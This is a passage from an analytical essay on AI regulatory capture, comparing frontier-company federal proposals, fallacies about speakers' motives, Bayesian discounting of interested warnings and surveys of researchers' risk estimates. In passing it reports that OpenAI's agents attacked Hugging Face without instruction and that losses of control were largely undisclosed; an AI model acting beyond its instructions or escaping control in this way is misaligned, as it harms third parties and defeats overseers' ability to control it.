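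*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study led from Trinity College Dublin, lists 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for them in 100 news articles and found 249 instances, with only 11 articles containing none. The list is broad. It includes lobbying and bribery, but also exaggerating what AI can do, complaining about unfair rules and disregarding copyright law. The researchers could count an instance without showing that any policy had moved away from the public interest, which falls well short of what Carpenter and Moss require.

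The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that members of a private research forum had collected, but in only 3% of the 75 that the team sampled from Reuters coverage around major AI policy events. Two people coded each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and no mechanisms in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

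The study by Birhane and colleagues is useful as a catalogue of tactics and arguments to watch for, but they say they weren't trying to measure how much capture occurs. The most common argument, which they found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Companies have an interest in saying so, but it is sometimes true, as the research on drug approval suggests.

### A $5 million cost and a $500 million threshold

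A rule can favour large companies even if none of them lobbied for it, because many compliance costs don't grow with a firm's size. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $5 million a year on audits and paperwork. That is 0.01% of revenue for a firm with $50 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $50 million, and could wipe out the smaller firm's profit. Erickson makes this objection to the audits that Amodei wants. Kahn, who favours regulating AI, accepts that big companies find it easier to comply.

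California and New York exempt firms with revenue below $500 million from their heavier duties. This spares small firms the burden, but it also means that a firm's costs jump when it crosses the threshold. Suppose a firm makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, and complying would cost it $5 million. Just below the threshold, it earns about $100 million. If its revenue grows to $510 million, it earns $97 million after the compliance cost, and its profit doesn't exceed $100 million until revenue passes $525 million. Some firms respond to such thresholds by staying small. In France, where many employment rules begin at 50 workers, an unusually large number of firms have 49. Lawmakers can reduce the jump in costs by phasing in the duties or charging a fee that rises gradually with revenue.

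For frontier AI, an edge of this size matters little. If a company spends $1 billion on training, $5 million for compliance adds only 0.5%. A compulsory delay could hurt a new competitor far more. If a startup with no other product spends $50 million a month, a 60-day wait for approval costs it about $100 million, while an established company keeps selling its older models. Anyone worried about capture should therefore look more closely at waiting times, and at who can lengthen them, than at audit fees.

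Erickson would prefer to rely on liability, because its cost depends on what a product does. He complains that Amodei's September essay doesn't mention liability. But Anthropic had proposed in June that complying with a federal law shouldn't make a company immune from liability claims under state law.

### Four questions for the companies' own proposals

A charge of capture is easier to test with questions about a law's text: who is exempt, who chooses and pays the evaluators, who can block a release, and what happens to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The same questions apply to the federal proposals that three of the leading companies published in June 2026.

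Anthropic (2026) called its proposal the *Advanced AI Framework*. A draft bill based on it leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026) sharply criticised the bill in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. OpenAI issued a blueprint, which Khan (2026) examined clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggests a private regulator, paid for by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. One model for this regulator is FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers.

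| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who is covered?** | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of the most capable models, with no figure given | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, until a test of abilities replaces that line |
| **Who chooses and pays the evaluators?** | The developer hires one; pooled funding and random assignment are options | The government tests models; the developer hires an annual auditor | The developer hires an auditor, who reports to the industry-funded regulator |
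| **Who can block a release?** | The government, possibly only through a court | Nobody; the government tester can only recommend changes | The proposal doesn't say |
| **What about open-weight models?** | The same duties as for other models | Incident reporting that fits them badly | No separate rule |

**Who is exempt.** Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's. By Epoch AI's count from May, this would put around 18 models above the threshold instead of three, although the financial test would exempt some of their developers. The lower threshold would catch companies just behind Anthropic, which may look suspicious, but those companies' models may also be dangerous. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that California's 10²⁶ threshold might miss some powerful models.

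Anthropic has raised the revenue threshold in its proposed rules. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, its earlier proposal, suggested a cutoff of around $100 million. A company with $300 million in revenue and a modest research budget would now be exempt, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden small rivals.

OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups but doesn't say where it would draw the line. Khan warns that the tests and audits could work as a "tollbooth" for a startup reaching the frontier. Under Google's proposal, the new regulator might write the test that replaces the compute threshold, and its board would include industry representatives. Existing companies could then help decide which newcomers have to join.

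**Who chooses and pays the evaluators.** All three companies would let a developer hire at least some of its evaluators. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and many of the top ratings proved worthless. Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, but doesn't insist on this. Under its proposal, evaluators would at least publish their reviews, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk.

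Evaluators can also lack independence in less obvious ways. Erickson repeats David Sacks's complaint that METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Amodei has named METR as a candidate for access to Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's framework would disqualify an evaluator with a financial interest in the developer, but it isn't clear whether this covers an evaluator funded by a foundation that one of the developer's investors runs. The framework asks evaluators to disclose their funding, and a law could also specify which donors disqualify them.

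Under Google's plan, auditors would send their reports confidentially to the regulator, and companies could respond to the findings before the reports were finished. Confidentiality would protect security secrets but also keep embarrassing results from the public. Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as voluntary.

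Industries have controlled their regulators before. In North Carolina, practising dentists held most of the seats on the state's dental board, which ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board wasn't immune from antitrust law, because the state hadn't actively supervised it. Google proposes federal supervision, but its protection depends on whether the supervisor has the staff and the will to overrule the industry. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, would require the government to approve private evaluators and to keep the power to act when they fail.

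OpenAI's plan for CAISI to test models before release avoids much of the hiring problem. But the companies would help CAISI develop its methods. Khan considers this the plan's most lasting source of industry influence, because whoever defines the measurement decides what counts as dangerous. She also points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might be able to do the audits itself instead of certifying a new industry of private auditors.

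Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer makes the final decision on whether to release a model. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. The check would therefore be weakest when the agency was most overloaded. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. She accepts that not giving one official a veto over new models is a legitimate aim, and the 18-day restriction on Fable 5 gives that concern a practical basis. OpenAI's November proposal for capability thresholds appears stricter.

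Anthropic's framework would let the government block models, and it lists several ways to limit that power. Under one of them, an agency could act only on specified violations, such as a missing report or an independent evaluator's finding of a significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. This would make another order like June's harder to issue. But it would also make the evaluator's verdict decisive, so a company that found a lenient evaluator could prevent the government from acting. If Congress adopts this limit, it has a strong reason to require random assignment of evaluators.

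A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. It also can't see how they use the model, so it may never learn of an incident it would have to report. Khan calls this a hole in OpenAI's plan. Anthropic's framework would let an agency restrict access to a model already in use, but that would come too late for downloaded weights. To get the same protection, an agency would have to be stricter before an open-weight model came out.

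Either choice would favour some companies over others. Exempting open models would help companies that release their weights, while requiring every model to be recallable would effectively ban open weights near the frontier. Erickson thinks Meta has the most to lose from an approval process, because of its open models. For the public, open models reduce dependence on a few large companies but make dangerous abilities harder to contain.

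The four questions leave out the choice of which harms to address. Anthropic and OpenAI both include loss of control, while Google's proposed standards for frontier models concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A month after Google published them, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) criticises Google's influence over this choice.

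The laws a proposal would repeal also matter. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI's methods were ready, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones could work. A company that wanted weak regulation would benefit from that gap. Anthropic would accept a federal override only if it were narrow and the federal law were at least as strong as the measures in Anthropic's own framework.

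None of the three proposals is a case of capture, because none is law, but each has clauses that could help its author. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into legal requirements, so that competitors have to pay to catch up. Anthropic already publishes the kind of risk reports it wants to make compulsory, and Google notes that most frontier labs already have the safety frameworks it recommends. Requiring these practices is reasonable if they reduce risk, but if they are mostly paperwork, it only raises rivals' costs.

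### Amodei's complaint and the best answer to it

In August 2026 Amodei argued that people in Silicon Valley misuse the idea of capture. As Kahn reports, he wrote that libertarians there tend to assume all regulation slows technology and ends in capture, while people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views too simple because the effect depends on what the rules are. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, usually by exempting the smaller competitors. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he had earlier said that the company didn't support SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the largest laboratories.

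In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) explains that Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate power but blames the technology. Models improve as developers spend more on them, so the richest companies have an advantage with or without regulation. Amodei also said that good rules would leave room for open-weight models. In the post archived by The Code, he supports testing those models only as they get closer to the frontier, and backs a FINRA-like body of the kind Google proposes.

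He is right that support from a large company doesn't establish capture. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* noted in 2023 that challengers were also asking for government intervention, which would be odd if every safety rule served only the leaders. Wei and colleagues add that some companies' accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. A company that would profit from having no rules has as much of a stake in the debate as one that would profit from strict rules.

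The best answer to Amodei's claim that he favours smaller competitors is that his exemptions cover startups with $50 million in revenue, which don't threaten Anthropic, but not companies about to reach the frontier, which do. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader. If a law makes only the leader wait 60 days before using its newest model for research, the follower can catch up by as much as two months. If the law covers both, the gap may stay the same. Anthropic's framework, with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would cover many followers.

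His reply also does little to address capture that develops later. An agency that keeps updating its standards needs advice, and the leading companies will usually know the most. Khan warns that a body with this much discretion is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. She notes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out the usual procedure for changing binding federal rules, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and gives its reasons. Adding that procedure would slow the quick updates that Winter and Bullock want, but it would let a new competitor object before a technical standard shut it out.

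## When a speaker's motives bear on an argument

Critics who warn of regulatory capture often point out only that a company would gain from the rule it supports. That may be true, but how much it should count depends on whether the company has offered reasons that others can check or only its word.

### Five related mistakes

Suppose Harrow Dyes publishes a calculation that the proposed cap would save the town more than it costs the plants. An opponent replies that the calculation must be wrong because Harrow benefits when the cap hurts its rivals. This is a circumstantial ad hominem, which means rejecting an argument because the speaker's interests or situation would lead them to make it. Harrow may have that motive, but its calculation could still be correct.

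A tu quoque (Latin for "you too") points to a speaker's hypocrisy instead of their interest in the outcome. Bradley Dowden's article on fallacies in the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes it as concluding that someone's argument against an act must be faulty because they have done it themselves. Harrow's night shift did empty tanks into the river, but that doesn't change what the solvent costs the town.

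The genetic fallacy is broader and doesn't have to involve an accusation. Dowden defines it as judging a claim by its origin when the origin is irrelevant. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream is an equally poor reason to accept or reject the structure.

Poisoning the well means discrediting people before they speak. The phrase comes from John Henry Newman's quarrel with Charles Kingsley in 1864. Kingsley had accused the Catholic clergy of caring little for truth, and Newman complained that readers would now discount any defence he offered. An AI company is in a similar position if its critics dismiss both its warnings and its denials as marketing.

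C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" in the 1940s for the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining what led them to the error. He named it after an imaginary character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. Lewis thought we should establish that a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. If a man believes he has a large bank balance, studying his psychology won't show whether this is wishful thinking. Someone has to check his arithmetic first, and his psychology becomes relevant only if he got it wrong.

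Both sides of the AI debate make the mistake of explaining an opponent's view by motive before showing that the view is wrong. Someone who attributes Dario Amodei's warnings to his stake in Anthropic, or David Sacks's lack of alarm to his career in venture capital, has already assumed an answer about how dangerous the models are.

### Walton's questions

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) that attacks on a speaker are sometimes reasonable. *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), which he wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, gives questions for telling when. In plain words, the main ones are:

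1. Does good evidence support the accusation?
2. Does the speaker's credibility matter in this kind of discussion?
3. Does the critic conclude that the claim is false, or only that the speaker's word deserves less weight?

When a speaker is accused of bias, Walton also asks whether the bias is harmful or normal for the setting. A lobbyist at a hearing is openly partisan, and everyone allows for it, but the same partisanship would be scandalous in an expert the town hired to measure the river. When a speaker is accused of inconsistency, he asks whether the speaker can explain it. Harrow could say it polluted because it couldn't afford to be the only plant with filters.

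The third question matters most. If Harrow has a motive to exaggerate, it makes sense to measure the river ourselves, but it is a fallacy to conclude that the river is clean.

### Arguments and testimony

People can test an argument without trusting its author, if the author has supplied the steps and the evidence. When they accept testimony, they rely on the speaker's word, so the speaker's honesty, knowledge and interests are part of the evidence. In James Boswell's *Life of Samuel Johnson* (1791), Johnson says that people may disregard testimony if they know someone paid for it, but can't help paying attention to a good argument. He compares testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits just as hard when a child shoots it.

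Calls to slow AI down rest on both testimony and evidence that others can check. Elon Musk said in September that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). His argument relies on those people's word, so it is fair to ask about their shares and salaries. The computer scientist Dawn Song, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of AI companies, cited two hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Other researchers can examine tests like these, so her interests matter much less.

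The distinction is not sharp, because most arguments contain some facts that the audience has to take on trust, as Harrow's would if its own laboratory had estimated the town's savings. An interested speaker can also mislead people with true facts by leaving others out. Suppose a company runs 20 studies of a useless medicine, and each has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will. If one does, the company can publish that study alone, and a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong. A motive is therefore a good reason to ask what the speaker has left out, even when the published argument is sound.

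### Tobacco money and unpublished safety tests

Tobacco research is the standard example of why funding matters. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), examined 106 reviews. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) found passive smoking harmless. Of the 75 reviews by other authors, 10 (13%) found it harmless. The gap remained after Barnes and Bero accounted for the quality of the reviews.

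Passive smoking is harmful, so the figures show how often each group got the answer wrong. An industry-linked author's verdict of "harmless" was almost no evidence of safety, because a reader could expect it whatever the truth was. The industry may have hired people who already doubted the danger rather than changing anyone's mind, but that doesn't affect how much a reader should trust the verdict.

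A paid critic may still have a good argument. In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking Japanese women were more likely to die of lung cancer if their husbands smoked. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, publicised a claim by the statistician Nathan Mantel that Hirayama had made a mathematical error. Such an error would have been just as real with the industry's money behind the claim, but Hirayama hadn't made one. *Hirayama's Work Has Stood the Test of Time* (Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, 2000) describes an internal industry memo in which two of the industry's own consultants sided with him.

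When a company doesn't publish its safety results, outsiders have only its word for them. Suppose a developer announces that its new model failed to help an amateur make a biological weapon in every internal test. Nobody outside the company can repeat the tests, see how hard the testers tried or find out which results were left out. The developer wants to sell the model, so it has a reason to test gently. A sensible reader would give the announcement some weight, but much less than they would give the same result from a tester with no stake in the sale.

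In defending Fable 5, Anthropic claimed that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anyone with those models and the details of the technique could test this. Anthropic also said that government researchers had praised its safeguards, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for that unless the researchers publish their own account.

An announcement that a model is *dangerous* is harder to discount, because the news could hurt the company by frightening customers or help it by advertising how powerful the model is. In either case, people need to trust the company less if it publishes its methods or lets outsiders repeat the tests.

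### How much to discount a warning

Probability can make the idea of a discount more exact. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that some risk is serious, and then hears someone warn about it. Let *a* be the chance that the speaker would give the warning if the risk were serious, and *b* the chance that they would give it if it weren't. By Bayes' theorem, the listener should now put the chance that the risk is serious at

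0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*).

| Speaker | Warns if the risk is serious (*a*) | Warns if it isn't (*b*) | Chance it is serious, after the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Disinterested expert** | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| **Speaker who gains by warning** | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| **Speaker who would warn regardless** | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| **Speaker who loses by warning** | 40% | 2% | 90% |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such risks, 300 are serious. The disinterested expert warns about 270 of the serious ones and 70 of the others, so 270 of 340 warnings, or 79%, are right. The speaker who gains by warning also catches 270 serious risks but raises 420 false alarms, so only 270 of 690 warnings, or 39%, are right.

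No warning in the table lowers the chance below 30%. That would require *b* to be larger than *a*, meaning the speaker warned more often about harmless things than about dangerous ones, and an interest in warning doesn't normally have that effect. Bias can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't by itself show that the warning is false. A critic who says "they profit from fear, so there is nothing to fear" has gone from 30% to 0%, when the profit motive justifies, at most, ignoring the warning and staying at 30%.

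Warnings from five speakers like the one in the second row would together raise the chance to about 76% if each speaker decided independently whether to warn. If they were all acting on the same interest, the warnings after the first would add very little. The number of AI executives who have signed a statement is therefore less informative than it looks.

The calculation also shows that a critic has to supply an estimate of how often a company would raise a false alarm. Knowing that the company has an interest doesn't establish whether it would do so 20% of the time or 90%, and most of the disagreement is about that number. Critics of AI companies usually assume a number, whereas Barnes and Bero had evidence for the equivalent one in tobacco research.

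Ordinary people seem able to reason roughly in this way. In *Because Hitler Did It!* (2012), Adam Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Madsen studied a kind of ad hominem in which someone rejects an idea because Hitler favoured it. In Bayesian terms, the argument's strength depends on how much more often Hitler favoured bad ideas than good ones of the kind in question. He opposed smoking, for example, so his support for a public health measure isn't strong evidence against it.

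In two experiments, Harris and colleagues asked participants to estimate the relevant probabilities, then used Bayes' theorem to calculate how convincing each person should find the argument. In a third, they gave participants the frequencies. In all three, people's ratings closely matched the calculated values, so people don't automatically accept or dismiss an attack on the source of an idea. But the experiments weren't about financial interests, and they can't show whether people's estimates are accurate when the speaker is a company they already dislike.

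### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

Whether AI leaders' warnings are self-interested is partly a factual question. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) describes three popular versions of the charge, in which the companies are advertising their products' power, distracting the public from present harms such as plagiarism, or seeking regulatory capture. He calls all three "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

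His best evidence about outside experts is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a 2024 survey of people who had published at top AI venues, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of permanent and "severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. These answers date from two years before the attack on Hugging Face. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports similar results from the 2023 survey, in which between 38% and 51% of 2,778 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, depending on how the question was worded.

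Frightened researchers may have been more likely to take part, but that is unlikely to explain the result. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which mostly concerns the 2023 run, puts the response rate at 15% of about 20,000 people. The invitation didn't mention risk, though, and respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

The numbers are much less reliable. "Severe disempowerment" covers outcomes in which everyone survives, and AI Impacts accepts that nobody knows how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. It also cites an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when researchers showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in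 an earlier run of the survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the questions encouraged "baseless speculation" without specifying how AI would cause extinction. His complaint is that survey answers are testimony without a supporting argument.

Another large survey is compatible with Alexander's result, though the two may seem to conflict. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use. But someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The results do suggest that extinction is not most researchers' main concern.

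The London survey also supports Alexander, because about the same share of respondents named existential risk in universities as in industry. If companies were inventing the fear for profit, their own researchers should mention it more often than academics do. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, too, the academic and industry groups both had medians of at least 5%.

Professional forecasters with no particular stake in AI are also concerned. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent forecasting record, gave a 70% chance. The state laws address harm on this scale, which could fall very far short of extinction.

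Alexander's individual examples are more mixed. He cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until he left in 2023 to speak freely, so he is better described as someone who gave up an interest. The third godfather, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander remarks that he runs a $3 billion AI company, which encourages readers to discount LeCun's view because of his interests. Alexander objects when critics do the same to Amodei. LeCun dismissed fears of extinction years before he founded the company, although he worked at Meta at the time.

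Warnings from people who quit AI companies are harder to explain as part of a plot. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. Like the speaker in the table's last row, both men had something to lose by warning. Their testimony is good evidence that some insiders' fear is real, but poor evidence of how common it is, because employees who see no danger don't resign to say so.

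The outsiders aren't completely independent of the companies, either. Academics may hope for grants or jobs from AI companies, and *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety community, says its members rarely criticised these companies until recently. But while reluctance to offend a company is a reason to play down its recklessness, it gives nobody an obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of its product.

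### Beliefs older than the companies

Alexander's second line of evidence is historical. In October 2013, Amodei debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about how to stop superintelligence from destroying humanity. Amodei had no AI company then and, Alexander says, no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. His plan for pacing the frontier, nine years later, develops the same idea. Sam Altman also wrote about the danger in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, in a blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

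A profit that arrived years later can't have caused these statements, which is nearly decisive evidence against the theory that the leaders made up the danger to sell their products. It is weaker evidence that their warnings are informative. Someone who has been certain of a danger since 2013 might warn about it whatever the evidence showed, which would put them in the third row of the table for a reason unrelated to money. A view that changes with the facts is a better sign of reliability. Amodei, for example, now says that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, said in September that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

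One leader's beliefs also don't establish a company's motives. Alexander repeats a story from the *New Yorker* about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would avoid a catastrophic race. By his account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking in the same meeting how the company could raise more money and win.

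### Would the plot make sense?

Later events give some support to Alexander's third argument, that the plots would be foolish. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November quoted Amodei's estimate of the danger against him. Warning that a product may kill its customers also seems unlikely to help sell it to a bank. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and it isn't clear that this one has hurt Anthropic, whose shares rose the morning after it announced its delays.

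In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) explained that he talked more about risks than benefits partly because executives who praise AI can sound like propagandists. A cynic could reply that warnings are then better advertising because they don't sound like advertising. Amodei's explanation fits both a sincere and a cynical reading of his warnings, so it shouldn't change anyone's view of his motives much.

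The advertising theory is easier to check. If company leaders routinely exaggerate their models' power, their forecasts should have turned out far too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Most groups, including superforecasters and AI experts, had underestimated progress, while company leaders had overestimated it slightly. What the leaders predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18. These forecasts were about ability, not danger, but listeners who dismissed the leaders' forecasts as hype would have been further from the truth than those who treated them as modestly too optimistic.

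A weaker form of the distraction theory is still plausible. Van Erven thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from urgent present problems, and he could be right about the effect even if nobody intended it. The remedy would then be to give those problems more attention, and the motives of the people who warn about extinction would hardly matter.

### Sincere beliefs that pay

The best answer to Alexander is that a belief can be sincere and older than the company, and still change in ways that suit the company, without any plot. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related point in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to a different essay by Alexander. That essay defended a plan under which the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful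 rivals were about to catch up. Buterin objects that the plan is, in practice, almost the same as that of people who openly want to dominate, since both treat the danger as a reason for the good side to build faster.

This can happen without anyone lying. Of the people who feared superintelligence in 2013, some concluded that nobody should build it, and others that they had better build it first. Only the second group could end up running AI companies, so the leaders the public hears from today are mostly people whose fear was compatible with getting rich. Similarly, the tobacco industry could find reviewers who honestly doubted that smoke was dangerous. Money may then strengthen the leaders' view, since it is unpleasant to conclude that one's life's work should stop.

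Alexander's historical evidence answers this objection better for some of the leaders' beliefs than for others. The belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic is older than their companies, and many people with nothing to gain share it. The belief that their own company should be at the frontier has much less outside support, and it is worth billions of dollars to them. Their choice of remedy falls somewhere in between. In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

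Legum criticises Amodei's September proposals as "relatively toothless". That is a better criticism than the charge of a plot, because readers can test it by comparing the proposals with stricter ones. People can accept that Amodei is sincerely afraid and still want someone else to decide how long a waiting period should last and which companies it should cover.

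## What a company's conduct shows about the policy

Outsiders can only guess whether a company is sincere, but they can examine its conduct, such as dropped promises, letters to legislators and reported accidents. Critics often use this conduct to argue against rules the company supports. Its relevance to a rule depends on what the company did wrong.

### What each kind of misconduct would prove

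A company's recklessness is a reason for outside rules. If California's Attorney General is right that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, someone other than OpenAI should check how it runs its tests.

Broken promises are also a reason not to rely on voluntary policies, though they don't show which law should replace those policies. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and promised to write the tests for each level before training any model at the level below. The revised policy of October 2024 left that promise out. The company may have had a good reason, since it is hard to write tests for abilities that no model has yet. But a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw it.

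A company's hypocrisy is much weaker evidence about a policy. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait much longer than Anthropic now does before using a new model for AI research. Someone who finds this hypocritical still has to work out whether the longer wait would do more good than harm. If a company praises audits in public and lobbies against them in private, it probably expects audits to hurt its interests. That is slight evidence that audits would change its behaviour, but it doesn't show that the change would do more good than harm.

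A company's influence over drafting matters because it may have changed the text. Legislators who learn that a company's lawyers wrote an exemption should read it more carefully and ask who gains from it. They still have to find the fault in the exemption itself, because the same words would have much the same effect if a consumer group had written them.

A company's secrecy limits how far people can trust its evidence. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control that it acknowledged to California. If it now argued that its testing was safe enough without a new law, lawmakers would have good reason to ask for the other cases first. The same caution applies when a company cites unpublished tests in favour of regulation. Secrecy is also a direct argument for disclosure rules. Anthropic (2024) made this argument when it wrote to Governor Newsom that the public and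 lawmakers had no way to verify whether AI companies followed their safety plans or what their tests had found.

### "This company cannot be trusted, so do not regulate"

People usually want more supervision for a builder who cuts corners. Yet some opponents of AI regulation go from a company's bad character to the conclusion that the government should leave the industry alone. The argument needs a premise that they often leave out:

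1. This company cannot be trusted.
2. The company would control the regulation.
3. Therefore, the government should not regulate.

A draft executive order that leaked in November 2025 comes close to this argument. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, it blamed state laws such as California's SB 53 on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The draft also called SB 53 burdensome and the risk behind it speculative, which are objections to the law itself. The accusation of regulatory capture adds to these objections only if the proponents got a law they control. Companies do have much control under SB 53, because each writes its own safety framework. But that makes the law lenient, which is a reason to strengthen it.

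Even if the second premise is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Without regulation, a company already makes its own safety decisions, so a regulator that always did what the company wanted would waste money but leave the company in charge of those decisions. The public would end up worse off only if the regulation did some further harm, such as shutting out competitors or displacing a better rule. Displacement is a serious danger in the United States because several federal proposals would override the state laws. A weak federal law that left the state laws alone would do little damage, but the same law with a broad override could leave people with less protection than they have now.

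The premise of control is most credible when one company supplies the text of a bill, lawmakers lack the staff to rewrite it, the company hires its own inspectors, and no agency can tighten the rules later. It is less credible when large companies disagree about the bill or the government is hostile to its sponsor. Anthropic's position in 2026 was mixed. It was sending draft legislation to congressional offices, but it plainly didn't control the Commerce Department, which had just taken its main product off the market for 18 days. A company can still get a bad clause into a statute without controlling the government.

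Anthropic's admirers make the same mistake in reverse if they argue that Congress should pass the company's bill because Anthropic is the responsible laboratory, without considering what the bill says.

### SB 1047 in Anthropic's letters

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers would have had to set up a safety programme before training such a model, then assess its risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. A new state division would have overseen the process.

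Most of the industry disliked the bill. ThePrint reports that Google and Meta sent letters of concern to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in a letter that it was confident he meant well, but that the bill wouldn't achieve what he intended and would hinder innovation. The firm had an obvious interest in the result, but it made claims about the bill that Wiener could answer.

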